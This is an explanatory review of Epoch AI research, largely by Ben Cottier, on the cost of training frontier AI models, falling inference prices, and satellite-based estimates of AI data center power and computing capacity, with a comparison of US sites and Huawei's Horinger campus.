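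The estimated cost of GPT-3 fell from $49 million in Cottier's 2022 diffusion study to $4 million in 2024. The earlier figure covers the compute for the model's entire development, while the later one counts only the value that the chips lost. Renting the chips would cost about twice as much, or $8 million. If OpenAI spent four times the compute of the final run on the whole project, the top of the 2024 range, the cost comes to about $15 million. The remaining gap of more than threefold has to come from other inputs, such as the price or efficiency of the chips, and is within the error that the team allows for a single model. By the 2024 method, costs rose more than twentyfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, whose development had an amortized hardware cost of $90 million. Comparing that figure with the 2022 estimate for GPT-3 would wrongly suggest that costs only doubled.

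### The billion-dollar forecast

The forecast that drew the most attention is a simple extrapolation from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and cost $40 million to train. If the record training cost grows 2.4x a year, it rises 25-fold in about 3.7 years, passing $1 billion in late 2026 and reaching $1.1 billion by the start of 2027. Using the ends of the 90% interval for the growth rate moves the billion-dollar date to early 2026 or late 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected it sooner, saying in April 2024 that someone would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

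Amodei's date was too early, at least for OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on all its final training runs for released models, including GPT-4.5.

Cottier's date is close, and the public figures are somewhat below his trend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record in Epoch AI's database, using the same amortized method and 2023 dollars. As of July 2026, the most expensive run had cost about $400 million, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. His trend implies about $740 million for that month. Tenfold growth in 3.3 years is 2.0x a year, at the bottom edge of the trend's interval. On this evidence, the record will probably not reach $1 billion by the start of 2027.

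However, the chart includes only models whose cost Epoch AI could estimate, and developers have stopped disclosing the training details of many leading models. A run above $1 billion may already have happened, and developers have the money for one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion about every nine days, although the total also covers serving customers.

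The record has lagged partly because developers have put their compute elsewhere. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long and costly run.

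These shares imply that total research compute costs between 4 and 10 times as much as the final runs, while Cottier and his coauthors had assumed 1.2 to 4 times in the third method of their 2024 study. The comparison is not exact, because a company's research budget also pays for basic research that belongs to no particular model. Still, the cost of the final run now seems a poor guide to the cost of being at the frontier. It may be a better guide to the cost of following the leaders, since a competitor that learns which ideas work can skip some of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, so data from three companies can't settle the question.

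The 2023 forecast has been more accurate in one respect, because its starting value of $380 million for 2025 is very close to the record on Poleg's chart. Cottier chose that value when the most expensive system in his data cost $3.27 million. His assumption of slow growth after 2025 seems less reliable.

### The price of using a model

Developers pay for training, while users pay for inference (running the finished model), usually by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In 2025 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token falls for a fixed level of performance. They picked a benchmark and a score, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They went through models in order of release, kept each one that matched the score at a lower price than any before it, and fitted an exponential trend to those prices.

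GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 cost $0.12 per million tokens and scored 53% on the science questions, compared with GPT-4's 33%. The fitted trend for this level of performance is a 40-fold price drop per year. Across six benchmarks and many score levels, prices fell by 9x to 900x per year, with a median of 50x. The fastest declines all began after January 2024, and when the team excluded earlier data, the median rose to 200x.

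In a talk that May, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025), Cottier concluded that thoroughly testing what reasoning models can do might cost millions of dollars a year. These models write out long chains of thought before answering, and they do better the more one spends on running them. But soon after a capability first appears, it becomes cheap enough for many people to use, so society has little warning if nobody pays for the expensive tests early. He was unsure whether prices would keep falling so quickly.

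Later work has found slower declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, a study from MIT, found that the price of a given performance falls 5x to 10x a year. They gave three reasons for the difference:

- They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, while Cottier's team measured the price per token. A reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per question, because it writes so many tokens.
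- Their prices start in April 2024 and so miss the first years of the market.
- They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The first reason is the strongest. Cottier's team left out reasoning models because a price per token would be misleading for them. For the models they included, they also checked the cost of whole evaluations and found similar declines, with the largest discrepancy being 200x a year against 400x. So the price per token was a reasonable measure for the models of 2023 and 2024, but a poor one for later models. The second reason is less convincing, because prices in Cottier's data fell fastest after January 2024, the period that Gundlach and colleagues cover.

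Both teams agree that how fast prices fall depends heavily on the level of performance. In the MIT data, the price of achieving the highest scores on the science questions fell 31x a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7x. The MIT team also tried to separate technical progress from competition. They looked only at open-weight models, which should sell near cost because any hosting company can offer them, and divided out the falling price of hardware. They attributed the remaining decline of about 3x a year to better algorithms.

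Epoch AI returned to the subject in September 2026 with a longer record that includes reasoning models. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by a factor of 13 a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes the work, compares a version of OpenAI's o3 from January 2025 with GPT-5.6 Luna, released just under 18 months later. Both score 75% on the science questions, but o3 cost 30 cents a question and Luna cost 0.04 cents.

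The new study also helps explain the wide range in Cottier's results. The price of a performance level falls 75x a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7x a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. Many of Cottier's score levels were only a year or so old, so he was mostly measuring the early, fast declines. He was right to doubt that the pace would last for any single level of performance, though prices fall quickly again each time models reach a new level.

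One reader of the summary asked how much of the fall in prices is a subsidy, since AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money. In 2025, Cottier's team had considered whether shrinking profit margins explained some of the fall and found no clear evidence that they did, but public prices aren't enough to settle the question.

Most customers also don't buy a fixed benchmark score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from 21,024 posted prices and uses benchmark scores to adjust it for quality. Prices fell about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026 by the methods statistical agencies apply to software, which compare each model's price only with its own earlier price. Adjusted for capability, prices roughly halved each year, still a far slower fall than 13x. The gap is probably largely because Zhu follows the whole market, while the Epoch AI studies follow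 the cheapest model at each level. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues had likewise found that the typical cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. People who keep moving to the newest models pay about as much as before, although last year's performance now costs very little.

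## What do data centers show about the growth and distribution of computing power?

Data centers are easier to study from outside than training runs because they need permits and are visible from space. Cottier leads a project at Epoch AI that uses permits and satellite images to estimate the power, computing capacity and cost of the largest data centers. Epoch AI's *Acknowledgements* credit him, Yafah Edelman, Rohan Parekh and others with collecting the data.

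Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025 with 13 sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. According to Epoch AI, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The share was 26% at the end of March, so growth in the database's totals partly reflects newly found sites.

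An AI data center here means one or more buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, that share an operator or hardware owner and run chips specialized for AI. The team focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will need at least about 100 megawatts (MW) for their computers, with a lower threshold outside the United States. It includes planned sites only once construction has started.

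### How the team estimates a site's capacity

The team finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. In the US, a company normally needs an air quality permit to install diesel generators, and the application often includes details that images lack, such as the generators' capacity and the number of planned buildings.

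Cooling is the main clue to power, since the computers' electricity ends up as heat. From the specifications of hundreds of products, the team worked out how much heat a cooling unit can remove, given its type, size and number of fans. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power capacity divided by its IT power. The team assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

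If nobody has disclosed which chips a new building holds, the team assumes they are the ones its owner was buying about three months earlier. It divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of server and network power, to get the number of chips. It then multiplies that number by the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The result is in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed.

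The team followed all these steps for Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Free low-resolution images showed when workers cleared the land and finished the roofs. A close-up showed rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the team recognized as air-cooled chillers. Crusoe, the company developing the campus, had published figures for the campus's power and number of chips. The team had six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Dividing by 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power, the figure in the database for the first building, which opened in September 2025. Each building adds about 127,000 H100-equivalents.

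Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but its estimates have been closer in practice. They were nearly perfect in two cases where the team learned the true cooling capacity. Elsewhere they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, though this is a weak test because the team had tuned the model on the reference data. The team expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The model once gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the team had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

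The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* criticizes Epoch AI's public method for not explaining how to analyze the images. This makes the work harder for others to repeat, although Epoch AI does publish its calculations for each site. The main rival, a model from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is available only to paying customers.

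### How fast the largest sites are growing

In June 2026, Cottier reported for Epoch AI that the record for computing capacity at a single site was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3x a year. In September, he and Axel Campos found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3x a year. The two rates imply that computing capacity per watt improves about 1.4x a year.

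That last figure is uncertain because the two records often belong to different sites. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus each held the computing record but not the power record. The figure also depends on the starting point. In August 2024, Google's Papillion site had 80,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, according to the two Epoch AI series. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 1.1 million on 946 MW by the middle of 2026. Computing per watt rose about 1.9x a year between those two sites, but only 1.3x a year when measured from Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents on 139 MW in September 2024.

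The 3.3x is also uncertain because it comes from only ten record-setting data points. Cottier ran 1,000 simulations that varied each point within its likely error, and 90% of the growth rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x. He also expected no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and a return to the trend around the end of that year. In late November 2026, Epoch AI still ranked Colossus 2 first with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, just ahead of Abilene with 1.02 million.

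The world's supply of AI chips may be growing more slowly than the computing capacity of the largest sites. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If the single-site record grows 3.3x a year, the largest sites are taking a growing share of new chips. But 2.5x is within the range of Cottier's simulations, so the difference could be noise.

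### What a gigawatt site costs and how long it takes to build

Amelia Michael and Cottier estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. About $26 billion of the up-front cost goes to servers and networking, and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, which includes running costs. A company needs the full $38 billion before the site is fully open. Annual running costs are only about 2% of the up-front cost, so an owner has little reason to leave the chips idle.

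GPUs use about 40% of a data center's power, according to a December 2025 analysis by Luke Emberson and Cottier. The project's default values give almost the same share. Each chip's power is multiplied by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, then by a peak PUE of 1.4, so every watt for a chip requires about 2.4 watts at the site.

In November 2025, Venkat Somala and Cottier found that several companies planned to reach a gigawatt within two years of starting construction. They counted from the first visible land clearing or construction. According to Epoch AI, they assumed that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is missing. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the tracked sites.

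Many of these dates were only planned, and data center plans often fail. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects companies to build only half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and only half of those to reach their planned capacity. Epoch AI avoids the weakest proposals by including sites only after construction starts, but the plans for those sites change too. Crusoe cut its Goodnight site in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four, and Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site.

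Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center program, is a large test of such plans. In April 2026 Elliot Stewart and Cottier reported that 0.3 GW was operating, all of it in two buildings in Abilene, and that six more US sites were under construction. They projected more than 9 GW by 2029. By November Abilene had 824 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is equivalent to about eight buildings and roughly 1.15 GW in total, almost four times as much as in April. Most of the projected 9 GW has yet to be built. The largest Stargate site by planned size, in New Mexico, should reach 1,750 MW of IT power in 2028.

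### Huawei's site at Horinger

Most of the tracked sites are American. In July 2026, only three of the more than 60 were in China (Liang, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, 2026). Cottier's most detailed look at the Chinese side is his November 2026 study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, which he summarized with Lynette Bye in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

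The campus has three zones with nearly identical buildings. Cottier left out the northern zone, where the roofs have too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four apparently complete buildings, with an estimated 286 MW of IT power based on the cooling model. Three of these buildings were running by August 2026. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower, and others showed colored "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that the fans were turning.

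Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists only 170 MW in operation. It leaves out the fourth building and assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the area. Cottier inferred from Huawei's chip sales, assuming a four-month delay before installation, that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), or 7% of Colossus 2's total.

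| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2, so its size explains only part of the gap. The rest comes from its chips, which do about 40% as much computing per watt. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chips to US export controls. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing capacity as Nvidia.

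SemiAnalysis's figures also suggest that China is short of chips but has enough buildings and electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 GW of data centers of all kinds in China, against 56 GW in the United States, a ratio of a little over two to one. The ratio for AI chips is about seven to one, because 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies routinely finish a 100 MW facility in under a year, with few power constraints, but that export restrictions limit the supply of chips.

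One site isn't enough to establish how much computing power China has. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's June data had put a third, Alibaba's in Zhangbei, at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, so its estimates for China seem to have changed considerably within months. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a project that could add about 80,000 H100-equivalents, judging by Epoch AI's projection for the same type of chip at Horinger. Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud providers, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and these wouldn't be included in any survey of sites in China.

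The $6.4 billion estimate of Horinger's cost is less reliable than the estimate of its capacity. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for all locations and chips, but Everlyn and colleagues report that construction is far cheaper in China than in the West.

### Power, secrecy and the limits to growth

In *What you need to know about AI data centers* (2025), Cottier and Edelman argued that electricity supply largely determines which countries can host AI. They expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US generation and 2.5% of China's, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of the UK's. Being close to users matters much less, because a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a thousand words.

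Their forecast now looks too low. In late November 2026, the 96 tracked sites, most of them American, already had 19.6 GW of total capacity, and the database covers less than half of the world's AI computing. Average use is typically 60 to 80% of a data center's capacity, but American demand has probably still come close to the forecast range a year early.

Sources disagree about how long the power supply can keep up. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports the International Energy Agency's finding that electricity production and distribution are barely keeping pace, and calls power grids the real bottleneck. Four of Cottier's colleagues, including Edelman, argued in December 2025 that power is less of a constraint than most people think, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The past year's growth supports their view in the case of the richest companies,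 which can build gas turbines on site and connect to the grid later, as at Abilene. Companies that depend on the grid from the start have fewer options.

Money could also become a limit. In June 2026, Isabel Juniewicz found that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In an August article listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Campbell Hutcheson used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both can be right, but further growth would then depend more on lenders and investors.

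Cottier and Edelman thought AI's effect on the climate had been small so far. AI data centers used about 1% of US power, compared with 12% for air conditioning. But they expected local strain, and a larger effect within a decade if data centers kept growing and ran on fossil fuels.

They also expected companies to keep training each model at a single site for another two years. Grok 4 used about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and at 5x growth a year, the largest run in late 2027 would use 2.5 million. They thought Microsoft's Fairwater site would have twice that. Cottier's June 2026 projections for site capacity are lower, with no site passing 2.5 million until November 2027, when one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million. A single site could still be enough for the largest run, but with much less spare capacity.

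Cottier and Edelman argued that gigawatt data centers are hard to secure because thousands of construction workers from many organizations pass through them, and nobody can vet them all. The sites are also hard to hide because their cooling equipment has to be outdoors. For this reason, they found the common comparison with the Manhattan Project misleading.

The argument is strongest for very large sites of the usual design. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling units outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. The team expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Sites below 100 MW are easy to miss, and together they could hold a lot of computing power. Satellite images also cannot show who is using the chips. AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud providers under contracts that are often secret, so a government could know about every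 large site and still not know which developer was about to train a very large model.
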